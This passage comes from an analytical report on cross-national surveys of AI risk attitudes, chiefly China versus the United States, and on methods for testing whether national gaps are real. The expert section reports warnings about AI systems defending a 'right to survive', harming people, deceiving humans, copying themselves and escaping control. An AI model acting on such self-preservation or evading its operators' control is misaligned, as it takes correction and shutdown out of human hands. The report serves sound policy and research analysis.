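| AI as a cause of extinction | last of five | last of five | – |

The students were optimistic about AI and also wanted the state to control it. Only 7% expected more harm than good from AI, and only 6% opposed regulation. Chinese optimism about AI therefore doesn't mean that educated young Chinese want AI companies to be unregulated.

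The students in the table answered the same question about everyday worry that American adults had answered in 2023. Surprisingly, a smaller share of the students said they worried little or not at all. The scales may not match exactly, since 20% of the students were neutral or uncertain. Still, judged on this question alone, the Americans would seem less worried than the students.

The students were much less worried about extinction than American adults. Only 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race. But the published question was about how worried people are, while Corvino and Li report the answers as agreement or disagreement that the threat is possible. The 64% who disagreed may include some who think it is possible but too remote to worry about.

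When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI that pursues the wrong goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. When they ranked the risks of AI, more of them put existential risk first than any other risk except surveillance and loss of privacy, which 27% put first. The two results can be consistent, because a student may think AI is unlikely to end humanity and still regard that as the worst thing it could do.

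Half the students expected AI to become more intelligent than people, and a third did not. Students at Tsinghua, who said they knew more about AI, were less likely to expect this than those at Peking University. In an earlier survey of Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields, which Corvino and Li also cite, 76% thought human-level or stronger AI was achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050.

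On the question most relevant to diplomacy, 61% disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", while 26% agreed. Corvino and Li read this as support for cooperation, which is the natural reading, but a student who thinks AI will be unsafe whatever the two countries do would also disagree. Any tendency to agree with statements regardless of content would have lowered the 61%, but may have inflated the 80% and the 85%.

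Corvino and Li stress that students at two elite universities can't represent China's population. They also point out that the answers on regulation and cooperation match the Chinese government's preferences, and that respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. Students who feared being identified may have given safe answers. This fear is less likely to have affected their answers about extinction, where there was no obvious official position to follow.

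Comparing elite students in one country with the general public in another is also a problem, and American evidence suggests it is a serious one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports two surveys that used the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. If students at top universities are generally less worried about extinction than the public, part of the gap between Tsinghua students and the American public has nothing to do with China. The higher agreement among ordinary Chinese internet users in 2026 also suggests this, though that survey used a softer statement and took place almost two years later.

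### How the format changes the answer

Even within one country, the share of people who appear to fear extinction from AI can vary tenfold, depending on whether pollsters ask about concern, ask for a probability, offer a list of dangers or let people answer in their own words. The results below come from two Rethink Priorities reports, which also cite polls by other organisations.

| Format | Sample | Share in percent |
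|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI might end the human race | US, 2023 | 46 |
| Extinction from AI very or somewhat likely, no time limit | US, 2023 | 44 |
| At least moderately likely within 50 years | US, 2023 | 22 |
| At least moderately likely within 10 years | US, 2023 | 9 |
| AI among up to three causes of extinction picked from a list | UK, 2023 | 17 |
| AI among three causes named without prompting | UK, 2024 | 9 |
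| AI as the single likeliest cause, picked from a list | US, 2023 | 4 |

Answers to questions about concern reflect both how likely and how severe people think a risk is, and Rethink Priorities adds that some people may simply report how anxious they feel. A time limit makes questions about likelihood less vague, because without one, people who say extinction is "somewhat likely" may be thinking of a distant century.

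Asking people for a number gives a different result. In another American survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. A 15% chance of extinction would be extremely high by any ordinary safety standard. But people rarely work with probabilities of this kind, so it would be rash to treat the median as a considered forecast.

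When a survey asks people to pick one cause of extinction from a list, it counts only those who rank AI above every other danger. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% from nuclear war and 15% from AI would count as deeply alarmed about AI in a survey that asks for probabilities, but would pick nuclear war from a list. In the US poll, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. The 4% shows how few people think AI is the greatest threat, but not how many think it is a serious one.

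Few people mention AI when asked, without a list of options, what could cause human extinction. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to type in the three things most likely to cause it in the next 100 years. About 58% mentioned climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 9% AI. In similar surveys by another organisation, 7% of Americans and 11% of the Dutch named AI. When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023, fewer chose climate change (38%) and more chose AI (17%). Perhaps people find extinction from AI plausible only after someone has suggested it, or perhaps they had already thought of it but were afraid of looking silly.

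One way to look for such embarrassment is to ask people what they think others believe. In its US poll, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years. The median guess was 13%, somewhat above the 9% who said so themselves. A few people may have hidden their own view, or respondents may have guessed badly. The same approach could be useful in China, where respondents may have stronger reasons to hide their views.

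Survey answers also depend on how AI is described. Early in 2023, Monmouth University described AI to Americans as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% expected it to do more good than harm. Two months later, 48% did in a survey by Rethink Priorities. That survey offered more answers between the extremes, but Rethink Priorities also suspects that Monmouth's phrase made people imagine a hostile machine.

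The high figures for concern come from questions that name the danger, as a treaty proposal would, so they are probably the better guide to how voters would respond if a government proposed one. The single-digit figures for unprompted answers would be more relevant if the government waited for voters to demand a treaty.

The question format can also create or remove a difference between countries. Chinese students and American adults both put AI last when ranking causes of extinction, but their answers differ greatly when they are asked directly about AI as a threat to the human race.

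### What experts in China and the United States have said

Officials may listen to experts more than to polls, so it matters whether Chinese and American experts describe the same dangers. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries. For China, they started with the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence and from there found other search terms, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment" (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). They gave priority to senior professors, people at leading AI companies, officials and officials' likely advisers.

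Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can show that prominent people in China and the United States hold such views, but not how common the views are. They acknowledge this, and describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an "influential minority".

The two sides sound very similar when they discuss AI systems escaping control. The director of a network security laboratory at Guangzhou University wrote in 2020 that AI systems would bring disaster if they came to defend a "right to survive" and did not hesitate to harm people for it. Computer scientists at Peking University argued that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, would by default end in catastrophe. China's cybersecurity standards body told providers in 2024 to be careful with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves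 or modify themselves.

The American collection includes testimony to the US Senate by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning. He warned that an AI whose goal includes keeping itself running has in effect acquired a survival objective, and that people may get only a few chances to make superhuman systems safe. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the same committee that highly autonomous systems could be misused or make catastrophic mistakes. Four senators focused on misuse, especially AI help with biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

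The differences are mainly in what else counts as a safety problem. The Chinese standards that warn of self-copying models also list incitement to overthrow the socialist system as a safety problem, and they require providers to suspend users who repeatedly try to generate banned material. Experts who call for "AI safety" may therefore be asking for partly different things.

In 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Bengio, went beyond parallel statements and signed a joint text. It warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" from misuse and loss of control. Because all the signatories endorsed the same words, readers don't have to compare translations or infer what each one meant.

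Chinese experts have kept raising loss of control since then, usually as one danger among several. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects views they published around the presidents' meeting in May 2026. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University names loss of control over AI agents, terrorist misuse and deepfakes as risks that cross borders. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University includes loss of control in autonomous systems on a short list of subjects for cooperation, along with cyberattacks and AI-enabled fraud. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-connected think tank, warned that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological and financial crises. Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, worries that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

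These are mostly international relations scholars writing just before or during a summit with the United States, so their emphasis on shared dangers is not surprising. The article also selects its examples. But loss of control now appears in mainstream Chinese foreign policy writing, not only in papers by computer scientists.

### Are the experts closer than the publics?

Researchers have measured the gap between the views of the Chinese public and Western publics, but not the gap between Chinese and Western experts. It is therefore unknown whether the experts are closer to each other than the publics are. If they were, governments could build an agreement on expert consensus and worry less about opinion polls.

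Joint declarations and collections of alarming quotations can't show how far apart countries are, because they leave out everyone who disagrees. The same method would make public opinion look identical across countries too. About 180 of the 1,028 Chinese students in Corvino and Li's survey agreed that AI could threaten the human race. A researcher could fill a long paper by quoting only those students, and they would sound as worried as anyone in America.

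Interviews with AI researchers suggest that there is no consensus. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion. One called Chinese companies "very application oriented" and more interested in making money than in AI taking over the world. This is hearsay from a few people, and the study describes its international comparisons as speculative. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen can also fear losing control of AI, since a system can escape its operators without improving itself.

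The same interviews found similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom, which participants contrasted with the mindset of Silicon Valley. If they are right, Western experts are not one group, and researchers in Beijing and Berlin may have more in common with each other than with researchers in San Francisco.

Familiarity with AI safety research may predict experts' concern about catastrophe better than nationality does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about this research were also the least concerned. Learning about the research may make people more concerned, or concerned people may read more of it. In either case, a Chinese safety researcher and an American one could easily agree with each other while disagreeing with colleagues at their own institutions.

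So the claim is plausible for the small circle of scientists who sign joint statements, many of whom are there because they agree, but there is no good evidence for it among experts in general. It also exaggerates how far apart the publics are on extinction. A proper test would put the statements from the nine-country survey to random samples of Chinese and Western authors at the same AI conferences. The gap between the Chinese and American publics is about 0.4 standard deviations on existential threats and 0.6 on losing control, and the gaps between experts would have to be smaller for the claim to hold.

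## How to test whether a national difference is real

Treating the gaps of 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations between Chinese and American answers as differences in opinion assumes that a 5 on the scale means the same in both countries, which Jungherr and colleagues did not test for those statements. Besides real differences in opinion, national averages can differ because of who answered, what the translated words meant, how people use a scale or what they were willing to admit.

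An analyst can check these possibilities one at a time, starting with the easiest. Checking the sample and the translation requires only the pollster's methods statement and questionnaire. Checking how people use the scale requires their individual answers, and detecting self-censorship usually requires a new experiment.

### Who answered

Many surveys of Chinese opinion use online panels, whose members have signed up to fill in questionnaires for small rewards. Nicholson and Huang (2023), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 people in China this way in 2018. They set quotas so that the sample would resemble the Chinese internet population. With quotas, the survey firm stops accepting young men, for example, once it has enough of them. The sample was still younger and more educated than that population, which is typical of online surveys in China.

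Quotas correct a sample only for the traits they cover. For the seven-country survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the firm Dynata filled quotas for age, gender and education, and 2,036 people in China took part. A sample can meet all three quotas and still include very few rural residents.

This matters for AI because the people who are easiest to reach online also tend to like it most. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, while people with less education are generally more concerned. Age can also make a large difference. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. If a sample drew 60% of its people from the younger group and 40% from the older one, 34% would be mainly excited. With the proportions reversed, 27% would be, even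 though opinions within each group were the same.

A Chinese online sample probably overstates enthusiasm for AI. To see by how much, an analyst can compare answers within the sample between graduates and non-graduates, and between city dwellers and everyone else. If the groups answer alike, having too many graduates or city dwellers has little effect on the national figure. If they differ a lot, the analyst needs to reweight the figure or give it a narrower label, such as "urban internet users".

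The interview method also affects answers, partly because people on the telephone have to remember the answer options. This effect is hard to isolate unless a pollster uses two methods in the same country at the same time, as Pew Research Center did in 2024 with telephone and face-to-face surveys in Hungary and Poland. A similar trial in Japan, with some people answering by telephone and others online, would show how much of the Japanese-American difference on Pew's question comes from interviewing by telephone.

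### Translation

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that this often blurs the line between types of extreme risk in Chinese discussions of AI. In English, AI safety mostly means preventing harm from AI systems, whether through accidents or misuse, while AI security means protecting the systems themselves, for example from theft of a model. Someone in China who says she worries about AI *anquan* could mean either of these, or national security, which uses the same word.

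The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but both names usually have the same Chinese translation. Chinese has a narrower word for security, *anbao*, but speakers and technical standards commonly use *anquan* for both safety and security.

Because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", a poll can show a difference between countries that doesn't exist. Suppose that in both the United States and China, 30% of people worry about AI escaping human control, and another 30% worry only about hackers. If a pollster asks Americans about "AI safety" and they take it to mean only loss of control, 30% will say they are worried. If the pollster asks Chinese respondents about *anquan*, 60% may say so. The Chinese figure could also be lower than the American one, if Chinese respondents think mainly of hackers and trust their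 government to deal with them.

Pollsters usually check a translation by having a second translator, who hasn't seen the original, translate it back into English. This catches plain mistakes, but it could easily miss the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", because a translator who knows the subject will write "safety" again however ordinary respondents understand the word. Asking a few dozen people what they think the question means helps more. Pollsters can also avoid the word and describe an event instead, such as an AI system that keeps running after its operators have ordered it to stop.

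Differences in strength between two language versions of a survey question are harder to find than differences in meaning. One test is to give bilingual people one of the two versions at random. Any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the language. Bilingual people are unusual in other ways, so the test is better at exposing a bad translation than at measuring how much it changed a national figure.

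### Response styles

Even with a perfect translation, people in different countries may use a rating scale differently. The standard evidence for East Asia is *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995), which analysed questionnaires from 5,162 eleventh-grade students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. The students answered 57 questions about school and daily life on seven-point scales. A bilingual team wrote the questionnaire in English, Chinese and Japanese at the same time, which reduces the risk that translation explains the results.

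Japanese students chose the midpoint for an average of 17.0 of the 57 questions and Taiwanese students for 15.0, compared with 12.7 for Canadians and 11.7 for Americans. Americans chose the ends of the scale 15 times on average and the other three groups 12 or 13 times, so in these data the habit of giving extreme answers is American rather than Western in general.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether these habits had distorted the comparisons. They first merged the three answers on each side of the midpoint, so that a 5 and a 7 counted the same, and then also dropped the midpoint answers. Japanese and American students had differed significantly on 47 of the 57 questions. They differed on 46 after the first step and 47 after the second. For students from Taiwan and the United States, the number fell from 47 to 46 and then to 44. Only the comparison between Canadians and Americans changed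 much, from 27 questions to 16, because those differences had been small to begin with.

In most of the comparisons between East Asians and North Americans, the averages differed by half a point to a full point. The Chinese-American gap of 0.70 points on existential threats is in that range. A preference for the midpoint could explain roughly 0.12 points of it, if mainland Chinese adults resemble the Taiwanese students, who chose the midpoint about six percentage points more often than the Americans did, and if all of those extra answers would otherwise have been a 6. Most of the gap would remain, although students in Taipei in the early 1990s are an imperfect guide to adults in mainland China today.

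Response style could matter more for Japan. In Pew's survey, the share of people who were equally concerned and excited about AI was 17 points higher there than in the United States. In Chen and colleagues' study, Japanese students chose the midpoint about nine percentage points more often than American students on questions unrelated to AI. If this habit carries over to adults and to Pew's three answer choices, it would account for about half of the difference.

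Some people tend to agree with any statement, and merging answers doesn't correct for that. Surveys can detect this habit by including statements that point in opposite directions. Jungherr and colleagues did so, and Chinese respondents agreed less than Americans with the fearful statement about existential threats but more with the hopeful one. A general habit of agreeing would have raised both Chinese ratings. Subtracting the fearful rating from the hopeful one cancels any habit that raises both equally, and gives +0.25 for China and −1.15 for the United States. The gap between these scores is larger than the gap on either statement alone.

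Pollsters can also ask people to choose between two proposals instead of rating them, so there is no midpoint to prefer and no statement to agree with. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* used both methods.

### Comparing oneself with compatriots

People also usually judge themselves by comparison with those around them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues, in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002), call the result the reference-group effect. They illustrate it with height. If men average 173 cm in one country and 183 cm in another, a man of 175 cm in the first may call himself rather tall, and a man of 180 cm in the second rather short. A survey asking men how tall they feel would then rank the shorter man as taller.

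Scholars of East Asia widely agree that people there are more group-minded than North Americans, but questionnaires did not show it. The group expected to score higher did so in 42 of 76 published comparisons, and chance alone would give 38. Heine and colleagues showed the 23 statements of a common questionnaire to 14 specialists on Japan, who had spent an average of almost 24 years there. On every statement, most of the specialists thought the Japanese and North Americans differed in the expected direction.

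They then tested whether the comparison standard was the cause. They recruited 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada, so that everyone knew both countries. Each person answered three versions of the questionnaire: the ordinary one, one that asked for a comparison with "most Japanese" and one that asked for a comparison with "most North Americans". The ordinary version showed only weak signs of the expected difference. The difference was large and in the expected direction when people compared themselves with the other nation, and it reversed when they compared themselves with their own.

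Naming the other nation in a question may simply invite people to repeat stereotypes about it, so Heine and colleagues also compared groups within one country, who would tend to use the same standard without being told to. As expected, Canadians of European descent were more independent and less group-minded than Canadians of Asian descent. But Canadians as a whole scored higher than Japanese students on both independence and group-mindedness, which makes little sense if the questionnaire allows fair comparisons between countries.

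Kusano and Jami (2025) dispute the effect in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?* They used two large international surveys that ask people to place themselves on a social ladder. People in rich countries place themselves higher than those in poor countries, and the correlation with national wealth is strong. They argue that this should not happen if people compare themselves only with compatriots.

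This rules out the extreme version of the effect, in which the standard shifts so far that national differences vanish. Heine and colleagues did not claim that, and they say that people also draw on introspection. Social class is also more visible than worry. People can see on television how foreigners live, but hardly anyone knows how worried the average foreigner is about AI.

People tend to judge their own worry against that of the people around them, which would usually make a real national difference in views of AI look smaller. Suppose two programmers, one in Shenzhen and one in Berkeley, both think AI has a small chance of causing a disaster. The one in Shenzhen, whose colleagues never mention the subject, might call herself "very worried", while the one in Berkeley, whose friends talk about little else, might call himself "not very worried". If the Chinese public still looks calmer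 than the American public in surveys, the true gap in expectations may be wider than the published one. Questions about concrete things, such as whether a hospital should let AI choose a patient's treatment without a doctor, are less vulnerable to this effect.

### Measurement invariance

Translation, response style and reference groups all change how an attitude turns into an answer. Statisticians describe this step with a simple model:

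answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The attitude is what the researcher wants to measure, such as how worried someone really is. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer the model predicts for someone whose attitude is zero, so if a country has a higher intercept, everyone there gives higher answers than equally worried people elsewhere. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a bad mood or a slip of the finger, and averages to zero in a large sample.

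Measurement invariance means that the intercepts and loadings are the same in every country compared. Researchers test for it at three levels:

- **Configural:** the same questions belong together in each country, so they seem to measure one attitude in both. The numbers in the model may still differ.
- **Metric:** the loadings are equal. Researchers can now compare relationships, such as whether worry rises with age faster in Japan than in Italy, but not averages.
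- **Scalar:** the intercepts are equal as well. Only now does a difference between average answers show a difference in average attitudes.

An example with invented numbers shows why comparing averages requires the scalar level. People in countries A and B are equally worried about AI, with an average attitude of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Respondents rate three statements from 1 to 7. In country B, the translation of "worried" is a mild word that people use freely, which raises the intercept of the first statement by 0.8.

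| Statement | Loading (both) | Intercept in A | Intercept in B | Average answer in A | Average answer in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am worried about AI | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| AI will cause serious harm | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| I would like to see less AI | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

A newspaper that printed only the first row would report that country B is more worried. This false gap of 0.8 is larger than the 0.70 gap between China and the United States in the real survey.

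With all three statements, an analyst can detect the mistake without knowing the intercepts. If people in B were more worried by an amount *d*, their average answers would be higher by 0.6*d*, 0.7*d* and 0.4*d*. The observed differences are 0.8, 0 and 0, and no value of *d* fits all three. In practice, the analyst uses a computer to fit the model to the individual answers twice, once with equal intercepts and once without. If the equal-intercept version fits much worse, scalar invariance fails, and the analyst can drop the faulty statement or let its intercept vary.

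This test requires more than one question. With only one, country B's average of 4.8 could come from an intercept of 1.8 and an attitude of 5, or from an intercept of 1.0 and an attitude of about 6.3. Pew's question about concern and excitement and the Ipsos question about benefits and drawbacks are both single questions, so neither can show that a gap between countries reflects a difference in attitude, however large the sample.

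Passing the test is reassuring but doesn't prove that a gap is real. A general habit of answering can raise people's answers to all three statements in B, and if the increases are roughly in proportion to the loadings, the model would treat the shift as a real difference in worry. *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) reports that Americans have a strong halo bias, a tendency to rate oneself favourably on everything, which distorts comparisons with Japan. After correction, Japanese respondents came out as more conscientious and more extraverted than Americans. The study concerns personality, and a habit of rating oneself favourably need not extend to AI, but someone who thinks well of new technology in general could show the same pattern.

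### Self-censorship

The model assumes that people try to answer truthfully, but people in China may hesitate to criticize something the government supports. Researchers study this with list experiments, which let people express an opinion without revealing it to anyone.

Nicholson and Huang's survey shows how the method works. They divided respondents at random. The control group saw a list (neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, the police) and reported how many of these they trusted, without saying which. A second group saw the same list plus the central government. Because chance decided who saw which list, both groups should trust the same number of the original four on average. Any extra in the second group must come from the added item, so the estimate is

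share who trust the government = average count with the item − average count without it.

If the averages were 2.85 and 2.10, the difference of 0.75 would give an estimate of 75%. An individual's answer reveals whom they trust only if they trust everyone or no one on the list. Researchers therefore include groups that few people would trust together, such as drug users and the police.

The table compares direct answers in China with estimates from list experiments, in percent. The first three rows are from Nicholson and Huang's 2018 survey. The others are from Carter, Carter and Schick. Their *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and about 2,000 others that November. The direct figures in those rows are from June.

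| Opinion | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the central government | 90 | 77 |
| Trusts the local government | 72 | 67 |
| Supports removing the president's term limit (neutral answers left out) | 60 | 37 |
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94 | 65–70 |
| The government works for the people | 91 | about 65 |
| China's system of government is better than any other | 86 | just over 50 |

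Studies disagree about how widespread the concealment is. Carter and colleagues put the average overstatement at 28.5 points. Robinson and Tannenberg's *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* found an overstatement of 16 to 22 points on four questions about support for the regime, while an earlier face-to-face study by Wenfang Tang found only about four points. Carter and colleagues suspect that Tang's respondents did not feel anonymous, because interviewers could have verified some of the items on his lists and people in face-to-face surveys sometimes count items on their fingers.

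The estimates are also imprecise, because people differ in how many of the harmless items they accept. Nicholson and Huang's estimate of 77% has a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 97%. That range includes the 90% who said directly that they trusted the central government, so the results are compatible with anything from no concealment to a great deal of it.

People may overstate their trust in government partly out of good manners, as well as out of fear. Nicholson and Huang found that people who adapt their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did. Expressing enthusiasm for AI could also make a good impression in China, as could expressing scepticism in some American circles.

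Whether this matters for AI depends on the question. Dai (2014) ran a list experiment in Beijing and found that people censor themselves especially on fundamental issues. In the table, the overstatement is five points for local government but 23 for the term limit. Questions about whether AI products are useful seem fairly harmless, since people complain about apps without thinking of politics. Asking whether the government controls AI well, or whether AI surveillance does harm, is closer to asking about the party. Questions about job losses are probably somewhere in between, because they touch on economic policy.

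Online samples may make the problem worse. Robinson and Tannenberg found self-censorship most common among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents, and Nicholson and Huang found more of it among people with high incomes. Several of these groups are overrepresented in Chinese online panels.

A researcher could test for concealed opinions about AI by adding "AI will do more harm than good" to a list of harmless opinions. With 1,000 people in each group and counts that vary by about one item from person to person, the margin of error would be about nine points. A survey of that size could detect concealment on the scale that Carter and colleagues report, but not a difference of five points.

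### Ambiguous questions

People can understand a question, answer it honestly and still mean different things by the same answer. Asterisk's essay *China's Last Bus* makes this argument about Chinese optimism. The argument concerns the questions that produced the most quoted figures: whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks, whether people trust it and whether they accept it.

According to the essay, many people in China have learned, not least from the layoffs of the 1990s, to see economic upheaval as something they can only adapt to. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will be left behind for good. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026, thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw, although the authorities had warned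 of security risks.

Two people in that queue may well both agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, but for different reasons. One enjoys new gadgets and hopes the agent will save her time. The other expects AI to take his job and believes nobody can stop it, so he wants to master it before his colleagues do. He would agree because he thinks a country or a worker without AI would be even worse off. The essay compares this with learning English, which people in China call beneficial even if they hardly ever use it.

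"Do you trust AI?" has the same weakness. People who say yes may trust the technology in general, believe what a chatbot tells them, or expect AI to bring opportunities they must not miss. The essay also cites figures of 95% willing to accept AI and 49% who think it will replace jobs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% of them both accept AI and expect it to replace jobs.

The argument shows that these questions can't separate enthusiasm from resignation, but not that resignation is more common. Even by the essay's account, some of the enthusiasm is genuine. The courses and queues are weak evidence, because people also queue for things they simply want. If hidden fear for jobs lay behind most of the optimism, Chinese respondents would probably agree readily that AI will cause widespread job losses. In the nine-country survey, they agreed less than Americans did, by about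 half a point. The strong version of the argument, that the two publics are equally afraid and only express it differently, therefore looks unlikely.

Pollsters could ask about AI's benefits to the country separately from its benefits to the respondent. They could also ask whether people would slow AI down if they could, which would help distinguish enthusiasts, who would say no, from people who fear for their jobs, who might say yes.

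### A 44-point gap, check by check

The gap that most needs these checks comes from the 2024 Ipsos poll, in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. Chance can't explain a 44-point gap. The next year's round, which Stanford HAI reprints, had 23,216 respondents in 30 countries, or about 770 per country, and a sample of that size has a margin of error below four points.

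Ipsos runs its polls online, so the Chinese sample probably leans towards educated city dwellers. If it represents only 60% of Chinese adults, and the other 40% agreed as rarely as Americans do, the national figure would be 65%. If none of the other 40% agreed, it would still be 50%. The sample probably exaggerates the gap between the two countries, but it can't account for all of it.

Translation is a minor worry here. The statement doesn't contain *anquan*, and most languages can express the comparison "more benefits than drawbacks" without a difficult choice of adjective. Someone who reads both languages could check the two versions in a few minutes.

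A habit of agreeing with survey statements would raise the Chinese figure, but to explain the whole gap, 72% of Chinese respondents would have to agree with the statement whatever it said, assuming the rest answered as Americans did. The nine-country survey rules out a habit that strong, because Chinese respondents agreed less than Americans with the statements that expressed fear. A preference for moderate answers would hardly matter, since "somewhat agree" counts as agreement.

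The reference-group effect should also be small, because the statement is about products, not the respondent. If people do judge AI products by local expectations, the effect would more likely hide part of a real difference than create a false one.

The poll can't be tested for measurement invariance because it consists of a single question. The best substitute is to look at the gaps on other questions. In KPMG survey figures cited by Asterisk, 73% of Chinese and 52% of American respondents were willing to trust AI, a gap of 21 points. For intentional use of AI, the figures were 88% and 48%, a gap of 40 points. All of these gaps run in the same direction, but they differ so much in size that there is no reason to treat the poll's 44 points as the true size of the national difference.

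If self-censorship led Chinese respondents to overstate their liking for AI products as much as Carter and colleagues found it did for the Communist Party, the Chinese figure would fall from 83% to about 55%. If the sample also represented only 60% of adults, and the rest agreed as rarely as Americans do, the figure would be about 48%, still nine points above the American one. Both assumptions are pessimistic, and AI products are probably a much less sensitive subject than the party.

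Correcting the sample and the scale still cannot show what people meant by "benefits". An adviser could safely write that Chinese internet users are much more likely than Americans to say that AI products do more good than harm, but would need different survey questions to support the claim that the Chinese are not afraid of AI.

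## Explanations from cultural psychology

Part of the gap between Chinese and American answers remains after these checks, and the most popular explanation for it is culture. But "culture" alone is vague enough to explain any result. Friendly cartoon robots could explain a survey that finds the Japanese calm about AI, and a dislike of uncertainty could explain one that finds them wary. A cultural explanation is more useful if it names a particular habit of mind and predicts which countries have more of it, because that prediction can be proved wrong.

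The table lists five such mechanisms and, for each, who would worry most and least about AI if that mechanism were the main cause. The last column shows whether the mechanism is relevant to loss of control or only to how people feel about AI products.

| Mechanism | Should worry most | Should worry least | Bears on loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of the self | Americans, western Europeans | Chinese, Japanese | Yes, through the wish to control AI |
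| Uncertainty avoidance | Greeks, Poles, Japanese | Swedes, Chinese, Britons | Only indirectly |
| Religion and friendly robots | Americans, Europeans | Japanese | Barely, since it concerns robots as companions |
| Perceived risk and family support | Americans | Chinese | Perceived risk does, family support doesn't |
| Worldviews within each country | Egalitarians everywhere | Individualists everywhere | Yes, through the question of who is in charge |

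### Independent and interdependent selves

In 1991 the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama distinguished two ways in which people think of themselves. People with an independent view, common in the United States and western Europe, see themselves as separate from their surroundings and try to influence them to reach their own goals. People with an interdependent view, common in China and Japan, see themselves as part of a network of relationships and adjust to it. If an office changes its working hours, an employee with an independent view might ask for an exception, while a colleague with an interdependent view might first find out what everyone else is doing.

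As AI becomes part of people's surroundings, how they relate to those surroundings could shape what they want from it. Someone who expects to control her surroundings may feel threatened by a machine that acts on its own. *AI and Culture* (Barnes, Zhang and Valenzuela, 2024), a review of recent research, suggests that individualists are more likely to see AI as separate from themselves and as an intrusion on their autonomy.

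Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in two steps in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. They first showed 373 people pictures of a person and an environment, with two arrows whose sizes showed how strongly each influenced the other, and asked which picture showed the ideal relationship. On a scale from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment), European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese respondents 3.62.

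In the main study, 348 new participants each read about one of six imaginary AI systems, such as a home manager, a tutor or a system that detects errors on an assembly line. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected with it. Then they chose between pairs of features, for example an AI with autonomy or one with little autonomy.

| Answer | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
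|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer an AI with autonomy (%) | 28 | 48 | 76 |
| Prefer an AI with feelings and emotions (%) | 24 | 44 | 82 |
| Prefer an AI that acts spontaneously (%) | 25 | 31 | 63 |
| Prefer interaction on the AI's terms (%) | 20 | 20 | 52 |

The groups differed least on control, which matters most for safety rules. Cultural group accounted for 5% of the variation in how much people wanted control over AI, compared with 17% of the variation in how much they wanted connection with it. The Chinese respondents' average for control was well above the middle of the scale, so they also wanted to control AI, only somewhat less than the Americans did.

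The Chinese respondents' preference for autonomous AI does not show that they would accept losing control of it. About three quarters chose an AI with autonomy, and half would let it set the terms of the interaction, but they were imagining tutors and home managers. A mother who would like the tutor to change her son's lesson plan without asking has not agreed to a system that nobody can switch off. To measure attitudes to loss of control, researchers would have to ask whether the operators should always be able to stop the AI.

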